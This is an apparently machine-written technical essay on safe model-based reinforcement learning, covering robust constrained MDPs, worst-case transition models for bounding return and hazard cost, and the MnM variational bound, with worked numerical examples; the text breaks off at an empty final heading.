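# Bounding return from below and cost from above with one learned dynamics model

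## The two bounds a safe policy needs from a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to choose actions in sequence, collecting rewards as its actions change the world. In the model-based version, the agent first fits a simulator to recorded experience and then trains there instead of in the world. Safe reinforcement learning also tracks the damage the agent does and limits it. Anyone deploying a policy trained this way wants a lower bound on the real reward and an upper bound on the real damage before the first real run. Both bounds have to be computed from a simulator that is wrong somewhere, and an error that makes the reward bound cautious can make the damage bound far too low.

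### Return, cost and budget

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

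Rewards further off count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, and the return of a policy is the expected sum

J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The value function gives the same sum for each possible starting state. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The upper limit, 1/(1 − γ), also roughly measures how many steps ahead matter.

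A constrained Markov decision process adds a hazard cost c to each step. The aim is to maximise the expected discounted return J_r(π) while keeping the expected discounted cost J_c(π) within a budget d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. The best policy may have to randomise between a high-reward action and a safe one so that its average cost equals d. Because the constraint applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the budget in some runs. Stricter versions forbid any violation at any step, which makes learning harder.

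### Why the model's own numbers lean the wrong way

The true dynamics are p*, and the learned model q is a fitted distribution over next states. Developers typically fit q by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded transitions most probable. That criterion does not include return or cost. They then train the policy on imagined trajectories. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as never querying the real environment during policy updates.

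During training, q alone determines the score, so the search for a better score finds places where q is wrong in the policy's favour. *RENEW* (2026) describes the result, known as model exploitation, as artificially high returns that do not transfer to the real environment. It happens because optimisation compares many policies by predicted score, and of two that are equally good in reality, it keeps the one whose score the errors happen to inflate.

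*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that, once policies can vary continuously, this happens for essentially every pair of distinct models, except pairs that rank all policies identically and models under which every policy does equally well. Considering only near-optimal policies does not prevent these reversals. The size of a reversal is more informative than its existence, and the paper gives an exact formula for how large it can be. Suppose the next-state probabilities in q are off by at most one percentage point for any event, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the formula caps the reversal at about 0.83 on a scale that runs to 10. At γ = 0.99, the cap is about 50 on a scale that runs to 100. A small error per step can therefore rank a policy above one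 that is better by half the scale. The result holds for any bounded signal, so it covers cost as well as reward.

That is a worst case, and the gap between predicted and actual returns can be small in ordinary cases. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared the two on only one task, Acrobot Swingup, a simulated two-link pendulum, and found small gaps over three seeds of ten episodes each. The paper attributes this to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step, which fits the formula.

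In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a 4-by-6 grid where every move succeeds, and set up a test grid where moves sometimes slip. The short route to the target passes hazard blocks, while the long one keeps clear of them. The expected hazard cost had to stay below 0.2. Training that assumed the slip-free dynamics were correct produced a policy that takes the short route, and training that allowed for slips produced one that takes the long route. The short route has zero hazard cost in the slip-free grid, so no budget checked there could have ruled it out.

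A safe policy needs a lower bound on return and an upper bound on cost. An estimate is pessimistic when it understates return or overstates cost, and optimistic when it does the opposite. Both terms need a named quantity, because the same model can give a pessimistic estimate of return and an optimistic estimate of cost.

### Keeping every model the data allow

The standard remedy is to stop trusting one model and keep all the plausible ones. The uncertainty set U (some authors say ambiguity set) contains every transition kernel P, that is, every full table of transition probabilities, that the data leave possible. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, draw it as a ball around the estimate for each state and action. The absolute differences in probability, added up over next states, may total at most

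√((2/n) · ln(S·A·2^S/δ)),

where n counts the observations of that state and action, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is a confidence parameter. For two states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and 100 observations, the radius is 0.34, which lets a single probability move by 0.17. With 10,000 observations it is a tenth of that. (Russel and colleagues call δ the confidence level. The radius shrinks as δ grows, though, so δ has to be the chance of failure, and the confidence is 1 − δ.)

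The worst-case return of a policy is the minimum of J_r(π, P) over all P in U, and its worst-case cost is the maximum of J_c(π, P) over the same set. If U contains the true kernel p*, the true return is one of the values being minimised, so it cannot be lower than the minimum. Grand-Clément sets the probabilistic version as an exercise: the lower bound holds with at least the probability that U contains p*. Whether U contains p* does not depend on the policy, so the bound remains valid when the policy is optimised, unlike the raw predictions of q. The upper bound on cost also holds whenever U contains p*, so a set with 95% confidence gives both bounds jointly at 95%.

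A bound is valid if the true quantity is guaranteed to lie on the correct side of it. A valid bound is tight if it is close to the true quantity. Zero is a valid but useless lower bound on return when rewards are never negative. Designs differ largely in how they trade tightness against validity, though sacrifices of validity are less openly acknowledged.

For a general set, Grand-Clément shows that even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case return falls below some number may be NP-hard, which in practice makes large problems intractable. The usual solution is to assume that the set is rectangular. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a rectangular set as one that decomposes over states, or over pairs of state and action. From here on, "rectangular" means the second, stricter form, in which an imagined adversary picks the worst next-state distribution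 separately for each state and action. The minimum can then be computed step by step, much as in an ordinary decision process.

Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. If one unknown, such as how icy the roads are, affects two corners, a rectangular set still includes models where the first corner is icy and the second is dry. Adding these models to the true set keeps the bounds valid, because it can't raise the minimum return or lower the maximum cost, but it can make the bounds looser.

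With both worst cases included, the constrained problem becomes the robust constrained MDP, where the goal is to maximise the worst-case return while keeping the worst-case cost within d.

### The multiplier

Most algorithms do not handle the constraint directly. They fold it into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary problem with reward r − λc at each step, so λ sets how heavily hazard is penalised. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common scheme, which alternates between improving the policy and updating λ. Each update adds α(J_c − d) to λ, where α is a step size, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative.

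Suppose the cost limit is 2, the current cost is 5, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The cost exceeds the limit by 3, so λ rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. For an action with reward 1 and hazard cost 1.5, the penalized reward falls from 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 to 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.2, and the policy starts to choose it less often.

If a learned model predicts a cost of 1.8 when the true cost is 5, the same rule lowers λ to 0.48. The penalty for hazards falls even though the real policy's cost is two and a half times its budget, and nothing in the training loop detects the problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to a related weakness that appears even with exact cost estimates. For a fixed policy, the multiplier's objective is linear in λ, so exact minimisation keeps the penalty at zero until mean cost passes the budget, then switches it on abruptly. With delayed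 estimates, the penalty can lag behind the policy. A model that understates cost is worse than a delay because the penalty may never be corrected.

Model errors and the multiplier thus affect each other. A policy trained on r − λc benefits when the model overestimates return or underestimates cost, and λ sets the relative weight of these two errors.

### Turning cost into a reward

The worst case over U is a minimum for return and a maximum for cost, but negating the cost makes both minimums. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2021) do this in *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* by treating the constraint cost as a negative reward. Ma and colleagues likewise write their constraint as a reward whose worst-case sum must reach a threshold.

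The cost constraint can also be written without negative numbers by using the safety return, the expected discounted sum of c_max − c, where c_max is the largest possible cost of a single step. The safety return equals c_max/(1 − γ) − J_c. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is 10 − J_c, so a cost budget of 2 requires a safety return of at least 8, and a lower bound of 8.5 on the safety return guarantees a cost of at most 1.5. Any method that produces valid lower bounds on return can therefore produce upper bounds on cost if it is run a second time with c_max − c in place of the reward.

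Running the minimization a second time is awkward because each run finds its own minimum, and the two minima may be at different members of U. In the 2020 paper, Russel and colleagues derive one worst-case kernel for the performance objective and another for the constraint. They then argue that in reality both signals come from the same trajectory, so they choose one of the two kernels, according to priority, and evaluate both signals under it.

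Valid bounds on return and cost need separate worst cases over U, even though there is only one p*, because nobody knows which member of U is p*. The cost computed under the kernel that is worst for return may not be an upper bound, since another kernel equally compatible with the data may have a higher cost.

The shortcut does no harm in the grid of Ma and colleagues, where a slip onto a hazard block lowers the return and raises the cost, so a model with more such slips is pessimistic about both. In the two-state site–depot chain, however, the machine earns reward and incurs cost in the same place. A model that moves it away from the site too readily understates both return and cost, so it is pessimistic about return but optimistic about cost. The two problems can therefore have different solutions even though the relabelling gives them the same form.

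### Three places to put the pessimism

Designs differ in where they introduce caution, and that choice largely decides whether one model can serve both bounds.

One option is to put it in the transitions. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) trains the model adversarially, so that it generates pessimistic transitions for states and actions outside the data. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that RAMBO, an algorithm of this kind, competes with penalty-based methods while needing no penalty design and much less tuning. The trouble for present purposes is that a bent model is bent in some direction. If the training signal is return, cost goes wherever the bending takes it. (A relative of this design trains model and policy together on a single objective.)

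Another option is to keep the transitions as accurate as the data allow and correct the reward and cost instead. The algorithm subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty about a state and action. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the penalised process is a lower bound on the true one and discourages the policy from regions where the model and reality diverge. For cost, the correction must be added. Because the two corrections are separate, they cannot conflict as two requirements on one set of transitions can. Both depend on the uncertainty estimate, however, and the 2023 thesis warns that such estimates are often unreliable for neural network models. A penalty that is too small does not give a lower bound.

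The last option is to leave each candidate model unmodified and search the whole set U for the worst one, as robust MDPs do. Separate searches for the lowest return and the highest cost can find two different models, and each bound is valid whenever U contains the true model. The combined guarantee may then pair the return under one model with the cost under another, even if no single model could produce both. This makes the guarantee cautious, possibly very cautious, and the amount of return lost depends on how much the two worst models differ.

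## Testing whether the two bounds call for different models

The worst model for return can be the same as the worst model for cost or different from it, depending on where the reward and the hazard are. An example with two states and one unknown probability is enough to show both cases.

### The site–depot chain

A robot works at a site and can withdraw to a depot. Each step at the site earns a reward of 1 and adds a hazard cost of 1. A step at the depot has no reward or cost. The robot has two actions at the site. "Stay" keeps it there. "Leave" takes it to the depot, but with probability u the move fails and the robot spends the next step at the site. The robot always returns to the site after one step at the depot. It starts at the site and the discount factor γ is 0.5, so a robot that never leaves has a return of 2 and a cost of 2, the maximum for each.

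The data narrow u only to the range from 0.25 to 0.75, which is the whole uncertainty set. The set is rectangular without further assumptions because it concerns only one action in one state.

The chain is adapted from Ma and colleagues, who use the same discount and range to show that the Lagrangian form of a robust constrained problem can have a different optimum from the problem itself. Their constraint reward builds up in the second state, which is the depot here. Every step is spent at either the site or the depot, so the discounted times at the two add up to 2. A threshold of 0.1 in their version is therefore a cost budget of 1.9 here.

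Let x be the chance that a step at the site ends with the robot at the depot. It equals the probability of choosing "leave" times (1 − u). Write V for the return starting from the site. The return from the depot is 0.5V, since the robot earns nothing for one step and is then back at the site. So

V = 1 + 0.5 · [(1 − x)·V + x·0.5V],

which rearranges to

V = 1/(0.5 + 0.25x).

Cost builds up at exactly the same steps as reward, so the same formula gives the cost. Both fall as x rises.

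If a policy chooses "leave" a quarter of the time, then u = 0.25 gives x = 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and V = 1.829, while u = 0.75 gives x = 0.0625 and V = 1.939. The return is therefore at least 1.829, and the cost can be as high as 1.939. With a budget of d = 1.9, the policy passes a check against the return-pessimistic model (u = 0.25), which gives a cost of 1.829, even though its cost could exceed the budget. The bound on return is valid, but the same figure is only a lower bound on cost, and the check needs an upper bound.

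So far nobody has optimised against the error. Optimising under u = 0.25 favours leaving as seldom as the budget permits, because leaving loses reward. A cost of 1.9 requires x = 0.105, which the robot reaches under u = 0.25 by leaving only 14.0% of the time. If u is really 0.75, that policy has a cost of 1.966. The budget requires a reduction of 0.1 from the maximum cost of 2, and this policy achieves about a third of that.

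| u in the training model | Share of site steps on which the policy chooses "leave" | Lowest return over the set | Highest cost over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.0% | 1.900 | 1.966 |
| 0.50 | 21.1% | 1.854 | 1.949 |
| 0.75 | 42.1% | 1.727 | 1.900 |

The policy trained on the middle estimate, with no pessimism (second row), is safer than the one trained on the model that is pessimistic about return (first row), because its worst-case cost is lower. Only the policy in the last row stays within budget for every u, and there the robot has to leave three times as often as in the first row.

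In the last row, where u = 0.75, the model predicts a return of 1.9 for its policy, but the guaranteed return is only 1.727. This model is pessimistic about cost but optimistic about return, so neither end of the range can support both bounds.

### The same chain with the hazard moved

If the hazard is moved to the depot and nothing else changes, each step has a cost of 1 at the depot and 0 at the site, so cost is 2 minus return for every u. For the policy that leaves a quarter of the time, u = 0.25 gives a return of 1.829 and a cost of 0.171, while u = 0.75 gives 1.939 and 0.061. The lowest return and the highest cost both occur at u = 0.25, so one model is enough for both bounds.

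The uncertainty set, the policy and the reward are the same as before, so a developer can't tell whether the two bounds call for different models from the dynamics model and the amount of data used to train it alone. The test also has to include the hazard signal.

### What the two worst cases must agree on

We can use a result in Grand-Clément's notes to determine when one kernel is the worst case for both return and cost. For a fixed policy and a rectangular set of kernels, let V(s) be the lowest return that any kernel in the set gives from state s. A kernel in the set attains these lowest values from every starting state if and only if, at each state, it minimises the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state.

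Because the set is rectangular, the condition can be checked separately at each state and action that the policy uses. The return bound uses a next-state distribution with the lowest expected V, and the cost bound uses one with the highest expected C, where C(s) is the highest cost that any kernel in the set gives from s. One kernel can attain both bounds from every starting state exactly when, for each of these states and actions, a single distribution both minimizes expected V and maximizes expected C.

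Three details matter in practice:

- If the robot always starts from the same state, agreement is necessary only at the states it can reach from there under the shared kernel.
- Worst-case kernels need not be unique. Where two next states have equal V, nature can choose either without changing the return, and only one choice may be worst for cost. Two solvers can thus return different kernels even though a common one exists. The right comparison is to take all the distributions that minimise expected V and see whether any of them also maximises expected C.
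- If the environment pays reward or charges cost on arrival, that payment belongs in the comparison along with the discounted value of the next state.

In the chain, the only uncertainty is where "leave" leads. Under u = 0.25, the policy that leaves a quarter of the time has a return of 1.829 from the site and 0.914 from the depot, so the model that minimizes return sends the robot to the depot. The cost has the same two values, so the model that maximizes cost keeps the robot at the site. If the hazard is at the depot instead, the cost is 0.171 from the site and 1.086 from the depot, and both models send the robot to the depot.

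The test result depends on the policy as well as the environment. A policy that never leaves passes trivially because u has no effect on it, even though its cost of 2 is over budget. A test passed early in training therefore has to be repeated when the policy changes.

### When the order of the next states is enough

For many sets, we can check whether the small problems agree without solving them. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives an algorithm for interval sets, which put a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability. The algorithm is based on the observation that the rank order of the states' values alone is enough to pick out the minimising or maximising model.

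The same is true of L1 balls, which limit the total absolute change in probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure for finding the minimum. It sorts the next states by value, adds half the radius to the probability of the lowest-valued state, and takes the same amount from the others, starting with the highest-valued. Reversing the order gives the maximum.

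In *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) generalise this to a condition called order compatibility. A set of distributions meets this condition if, for every ranking of the states, one distribution in the set minimises the expected value of every value function with that ranking. They prove that L1 balls and interval sets qualify. Maximising expected C is the same as minimising expected −C, so if V and C rank the next states in opposite orders, V and −C share a ranking, and one distribution in such a set gives both the lowest expected V and the highest expected C.

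Suppose an action leads to three states with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the L1 radius is 0.2, so at most 0.1 of probability can move between states. If the return values are 10, 6 and 2, expected return is lowest when 0.1 moves from the first state to the third, giving 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the cost values are 0, 1 and 5, they rank the states in exactly the opposite order, so the same distribution maximises expected cost. If the cost values are instead 1, 0 and 5, expected cost is highest when the 0.1 moves from the second state to the third. The two bounds then call for different distributions, though the expected next cost differs only slightly, at 1.9 under the return-pessimistic distribution and 2.0 under the true worst case.

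With L1 balls, opposite orders are sufficient for the same model to give both bounds, but they are not always necessary. When the radius is small, the worst case changes only the probabilities of the states at the top and bottom of the order, so swapping states in the middle makes no difference.

The shortcut fails for Wasserstein balls, which limit how much probability can move and how far. Put all the estimated probability on state A, with state B at distance 1, state C at distance 3, and a radius of 1. The ball then allows moving all the probability to B or a third of it to C. If the return values of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 8, moving to B lowers the expected return by 1 and moving to C lowers it by 0.67. If their cost values are 0, 1 and 10, moving to B raises the expected cost by 1 and moving to C raises it by 3.33. The worst case is therefore B for return and C for cost, even though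 the two orders are opposite. Zhong and Ye treat Wasserstein and weighted L1 sets with a separate argument that accounts for the sizes of the differences in value.

When the uncertainty set isn't rectangular, as with the icy roads, the state-by-state test may report a conflict between transition probabilities that could never occur together. A pass is still valid if the shared kernel belongs to the real set. With a single unknown, it is simpler to compute return and cost across its range and see where each is worst, as in the table for the chain.

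### Crashes, speed and shortcuts

For hazards that stop the robot from working, the worst case for return is usually also the worst case for cost. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone that crashes when its battery runs out because the real dynamics differ from the training model. If rewards are positive and a crash ends the episode, the drone earns nothing after crashing and incurs the cost of the crash. The crashed state therefore ranks lowest in return and highest in cost, so the worst-case dynamics for either bound make crashes more likely.

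Exceptions come from ordinary choices in how developers write rewards. If every step carries a penalty until the task is done, a crash that ends the episode also ends the penalties, so the crashed state may no longer have the lowest return. Similarly, a crash may not have the highest cost. At γ = 0.9, a single crash with a cost of 1 adds less than staying indefinitely in an area that costs 0.2 per step, which has a discounted total of 2. A model built to maximise cost would then keep the robot running in the dangerous area, while a model built to minimise return would crash it.

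The two bounds usually call for different models when both reward and cost depend on speed. Suppose a vehicle earns reward for progress and incurs cost for going fast, and the strength of the motor's response is uncertain. A model with a weak motor is pessimistic about return but optimistic about cost, because the simulated vehicle rarely reaches dangerous speeds. The same conflict arises with a shortcut through a hazardous area when it is uncertain whether the robot can get through. A model in which the passage is often blocked keeps the robot from reaching either the reward or the hazard.

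*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) is about choosing actions, but it has a task of each kind. In one, a quadrotor has to settle at an equilibrium that also counts as a safe state, so a gust that pushes it away is bad for both return and safety. In the other, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal. Well before the obstacle, drift towards the goal raises the return but also brings the agent closer to the obstacle. Right beside it, a push into the obstacle may be bad for both return and safety. One environment can therefore pass the test in some states and fail it in others, and a single failure at a state the policy visits is enough to rule out a shared kernel.

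In the gridworld of Ma and colleagues, slipping onto a hazard block is bad for both return and cost, but other slips can affect the two differently. Bumping into the outer boundary incurs the same constraint penalty as hitting a block, but leaves the agent where it was and takes only the usual 0.1 off the main reward. A backward slip also takes off 0.1 and incurs no constraint penalty, but it leaves the agent further from the target. If the uncertainty set allows the direction of a slip to vary, the backward slip can be worse for return and the bump worse for cost.

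Work on safe reinforcement learning also uses "conflict" to mean that a small policy change that raises reward also raises cost, as in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). There the dynamics are fixed and the policy changes, whereas the two bounds conflict when they call for different dynamics under the same policy. In the gridworld with rare slips, the policy faces a conflict because the short route has the better return but the higher cost. The bounds do not conflict over slips onto a block, which worsen both return and cost.

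Measurements of policy conflict therefore can't replace the test. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that reward and cost gradients conflicted less than 10% of the time in the first 200,000 steps of a safe-navigation benchmark. One explanation it offers is that both signals are sparse, which leaves most gradients near zero. The conflict rate can be low even when the two worst-case kernels are quite different.

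### A check with two critics

Large problems have no table of values to sort, but most safe-RL systems already train the necessary estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual pair of a reward critic, which estimates the discounted reward still to come from a state, and a cost critic, which does the same for cost. A developer can take a state and action from the data, list the next states that the uncertainty set allows, score each with both critics and compute the rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the states' positions in the two sorted lists. A value of +1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are opposite. The correlation is +1 in the original site–depot chain and −1 when the hazard is at the depot.

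The correlation depends heavily on which states go into the list. For example, two rooms might each have two possible next states. In the first room the return values are 10 and 9 and the cost values 2 and 1. In the second the return values are 5 and 4 and the cost values 8 and 7. The rank correlation over all four states is −0.6, which looks fairly reassuring, but within each room it is +1. If the robot can't move between rooms in one step, nature can never pick a next state that is worst for both return and cost, and the pooled figure hides this.

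L1 balls are different if they let probability move to any state, as the standard construction does. Nature then sends probability from every state and action to the lowest-valued state in the whole environment, so the relevant ranking is the one over all states. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, points out that if the critic is wrong about which state is worst, the altered dynamics visit the wrongly chosen state far too often from everywhere. The same mistake would distort the comparison of rankings.

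Critics also estimate the current policy's values under the training model, but the test needs values under the worst-case kernels, and their order can differ. Small errors in the values can also have a large effect. Grand-Clément shows that if the value estimates are off by at most ε, the kernel chosen from them can miss the worst case by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 2ε at γ = 0.5 and 198ε at γ = 0.99.

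Rank correlation also ignores the size of the values, and better critics would not fix this. In the example with three next states, cost values of 1, 0 and 5 gave a correlation of −0.5 and a disagreement of 0.1. Multiplying the costs by 100 leaves the correlation at −0.5 but raises the disagreement to 10.

A more useful number is how much the policy's cost can rise above its value under the return-pessimistic kernel. We first compute the policy's cost from every state under that kernel. We then choose the transitions at each state again, this time to maximize cost, and call the largest one-step increase g. Doing the same at later steps adds at most γg, then γ²g, and so on, so the true worst-case cost is at most g/(1 − γ) above the computed one. If g is zero, the kernel is already worst for cost and can support both bounds.

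For the policy that leaves the site a quarter of the time, the return-pessimistic model gives a cost of 1.829. Raising u from 0.25 to 0.75 for one step increases the cost by 0.057, so it can be no more than 1.829 + 0.057/0.5 = 1.943. This bound is valid and nearly tight, since the exact worst case is 1.939. It also exceeds the budget of 1.9, so the corrected check would have rejected the policy that the uncorrected check passed. With neural critics, a developer can search for g only among sampled states and may miss the largest increase. The result is then an estimate of the maximum cost, not a valid bound.

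## Training model and policy on one variational bound

Finding the worst member of an uncertainty set requires a search, and the result is only as good as the set. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) introduces MnM, a method that needs neither the set nor the search. MnM uses one learned model q, which may be wrong, and corrects the score of each imagined run for how much more likely that run is in the model than in reality. The corrected score is a lower bound on return for any q, so one objective can train both the model and the policy.

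A substitution in the paper's theorem gives an upper bound on hazard cost, which the paper does not mention. One model can then validly support both this bound and the lower bound on return, but sharing the model can make the bounds much looser.

### A lower bound from any model

A trajectory τ is one complete run of states and actions. R(τ) is its discounted return, p*(τ) its probability when the policy acts in the real world, and q(τ) its probability when the same policy acts in the model. Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) leaves the expected return unchanged:

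J_r = Σ p*(τ) · R(τ) = Σ q(τ) · [p*(τ)/q(τ)] · R(τ).

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own trajectories, with a weight on each that makes up for the model producing it too often or too rarely. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. So if returns are positive,

log J_r ≥ E_q[log R(τ) + log(p*(τ)/q(τ))].

Exponentiating the right-hand side gives a lower bound on return. The policy's action probabilities are the same in p* and q, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving only transition probabilities. The bound is called variational because q can be varied to make the bound as high as possible.

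In a single-step example, outcomes A and B each have a real probability of 0.5. The return is 4 after A and 1 after B, so the true expected return is 2.5. For an accurate model, the ratio of real to model probability is 1 for both outcomes, and the floor is exp(0.5 · log 4) = 2. If a model instead gives A a probability of 0.8, the correction is log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for each A and log(0.5/0.2) = +0.92 for each B. The floor is then 2.5, equal to the true expected return, so the inaccurate model gives a tighter bound than the accurate one.

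If the model q leaves out an outcome that can happen, the lower bound on return remains valid but tends to be lower. If q includes an impossible outcome, the ratio of that outcome's true probability to its probability under q is zero. The logarithm of the ratio is then minus infinity, and the bound drops to zero.

### Why the best model is optimistic

The gap in the bound has an exact form. Let q_r be the distribution that multiplies each trajectory's real probability by its return and then rescales:

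q_r(τ) = p*(τ) · R(τ) / J_r.

The difference between log J_r and the bound is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖q_r), which is the average of log(q/q_r) under q. It is zero only when q and q_r are equal. In the example, q_r is (0.8, 0.2), so the model with those probabilities gave an exact lower bound.

Eysenbach and colleagues derive the same optimum. They state it for their simpler training objective too, but prove it only for a more complicated variant with learned weights on the time steps. An ordinary dynamics model may also be unable to match q_r. The right tilt can depend on the reward collected so far, so the ideal model may need a memory of the run. And q_r reweights the starting state and the policy's random choices, which a dynamics model can't change. This matters here because the best policy for a constrained problem may have to randomise.

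Since q_r gives more weight to trajectories with high returns, its raw rollouts overstate return. The excess is Var(R)/J_r, where the variance is over real trajectories. In the example that is 2.25/2.5 = 0.9, so the raw rollouts average 3.4 instead of the true 2.5. The effect is smaller in the site–depot chain. If u is really 0.5 and the robot always chooses "leave", the true return is 1.6. Runs in which the first move fails have an average return of 1.8, and runs in which it succeeds have 1.4. Under the best model, the first move therefore fails 56% of the time instead of 50%, and the raw rollouts average 1.63.

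Eysenbach and colleagues consider this optimism helpful for exploration. In a 10-by-10 grid where random slips were equally likely in every direction, the model predicted slips towards the goal, and MnM solved the task faster than Q-learning, a standard algorithm, did with the correct dynamics.

In tasks with deterministic dynamics, the learned model should have nothing to tilt, but neural networks of limited capacity tilted anyway. In one simulated task, a puck slid towards the robot arm before the arm had touched it. In another, a running robot that had tripped was more likely to stay upright in the model than in the simulator. Both errors make the task easier to learn, but a hazard cost is meant to register events such as falls.

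### The objective for single steps

Training on whole trajectories is awkward, so the theorem in the paper is about single steps. Imagine stopping the run at a random step, with probability γ of continuing each time. J_r then equals the expected reward at the stopping step divided by 1 − γ. The proof applies Jensen's inequality twice, first over stopping times and then over trajectories, and arrives at

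log J_r ≥ E_q Σ γᵗ [(1 − γ) log r_t + log(p*(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)/q(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)].

The factor 1 − γ multiplies the reward term but not the ratio because the two count under different conditions. The reward at step t counts only if the run stops at that step, which has probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, while the ratio counts whenever the run reaches that step, which has probability γᵗ.

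Using Jensen's inequality a second time makes the bound looser, as the site–depot chain shows. The depot's reward is 0, and taking its logarithm would reduce the lower bound to zero, so 1 is added to every reward. At γ = 0.5 this adds 2 to the return, which is subtracted at the end. For the robot that always chooses "leave", an exact model then gives a lower bound of 1.48 on a true return of 1.6. With the same shift, the whole-trajectory form gives a bound less than 0.01 below the true return. The extra loss comes from differences in reward between steps of the same run, which the trajectory form avoids by adding up the rewards before taking the logarithm.

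The per-step form helps compensate for this loss by discounting later errors. If a model has a constant error at every step, its divergence from reality over an endless run is infinite, which makes the trajectory bound worthless. The discounted total is finite, though it can still be large. If the model's next-state distribution has an average divergence of 0.01 from the real one, the discounted total at γ = 0.99 is 1, and that term alone multiplies the floor by e⁻¹, or 0.37. At γ = 0.9, it multiplies the floor by 0.90.

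The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes another form of the bound, used in the TOM algorithm. This form compares how often the model and the real environment go through each transition, with later visits discounted. With KL divergence as the measure of difference, it is never looser than the per-step form, because model errors that don't change the visit frequencies don't loosen it. However, it requires estimating those frequencies, which is harder than comparing single transitions.

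The survey writes MnM's objective with log r where the theorem has (1 − γ) log r, and the practical reward formula in the original paper also omits the factor. In training, this only weights reward more heavily against realism, but the result can far exceed the return it is meant to bound from below. With a constant reward of 10, γ = 0.9 and a perfect model, the true return is 100, while the sum without the factors of 1 − γ gives a supposed lower bound of ten billion.

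### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

The ratio p*/q depends on the real transition probabilities, which are unknown. MnM estimates the ratio by training a classifier to tell real next states from the model's, given the same state and action. With equal numbers of each, the Bayes-optimal classifier outputs D = p*/(p* + q), so D/(1 − D) equals p*/q. For outcome A in the example, D = 0.5/1.3 = 0.385, and D/(1 − D) = 0.625, which matches 0.5/0.8.

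The theorem holds for any q, but Eysenbach and colleagues state that the guarantee needs a Bayes-optimal classifier. A classifier that can't tell the two sources apart outputs 0.5 everywhere, and the correction disappears. The supposed floor from the model (0.8, 0.2) is then exp(0.8 · log 4) = 3.03, above the true return of 2.5. Small classifier errors add up as model errors do. If the estimated log ratio is too high by an average of 0.01 per step, the floor at γ = 0.99 is too high by a factor of 2.7.

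The difficulty now lies in the classifier instead of the uncertainty set. In the site–depot chain, the ratio for a failed move is u/q, and a classifier trained on the same data cannot determine whether u is 0.25 or 0.75. The variational bound is valid for any q only if this ratio is correct, and the bound has no confidence level, unlike a worst case over the whole range.

A small gridworld experiment illustrates the tension. The researchers forced the model to make the same prediction for every state in a 3-by-3 block, so it gave some probability to moving through walls. Without the classifier term, the policy tried to move through walls and never reached the goal; adding the term kept it away from the places where the model was wrong. But the exact penalty for an impossible move is infinite, which is hard to optimise, so the researchers smoothed the classifier's labels to keep it finite.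 The smoothed penalty is too small for these moves, where the exact penalty would make the bound vacuous.

The version tested on continuous-control tasks, MnM-approx, leaves the classifier term out of the policy's reward because the term hurt performance there, apparently by discouraging exploration. The policy maximises ordinary reward inside an optimistic model. MnM-approx did about as well as MBPO, a well-known model-based method, on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks. It is a good way to learn a policy, but its predicted returns do not bound the true return.

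The direct evidence for the bound comes from a small grid where the researchers could compute every quantity exactly. The MnM objective stayed below the logarithm of the true return in that test. A later method, ALM, applies the same idea to a learned compressed representation of the state. According to the survey, ALM's value estimates were consistently too low, as a lower bound on return should be. Neither experiment measured a separate hazard cost.

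### The exponential version bounds return from above

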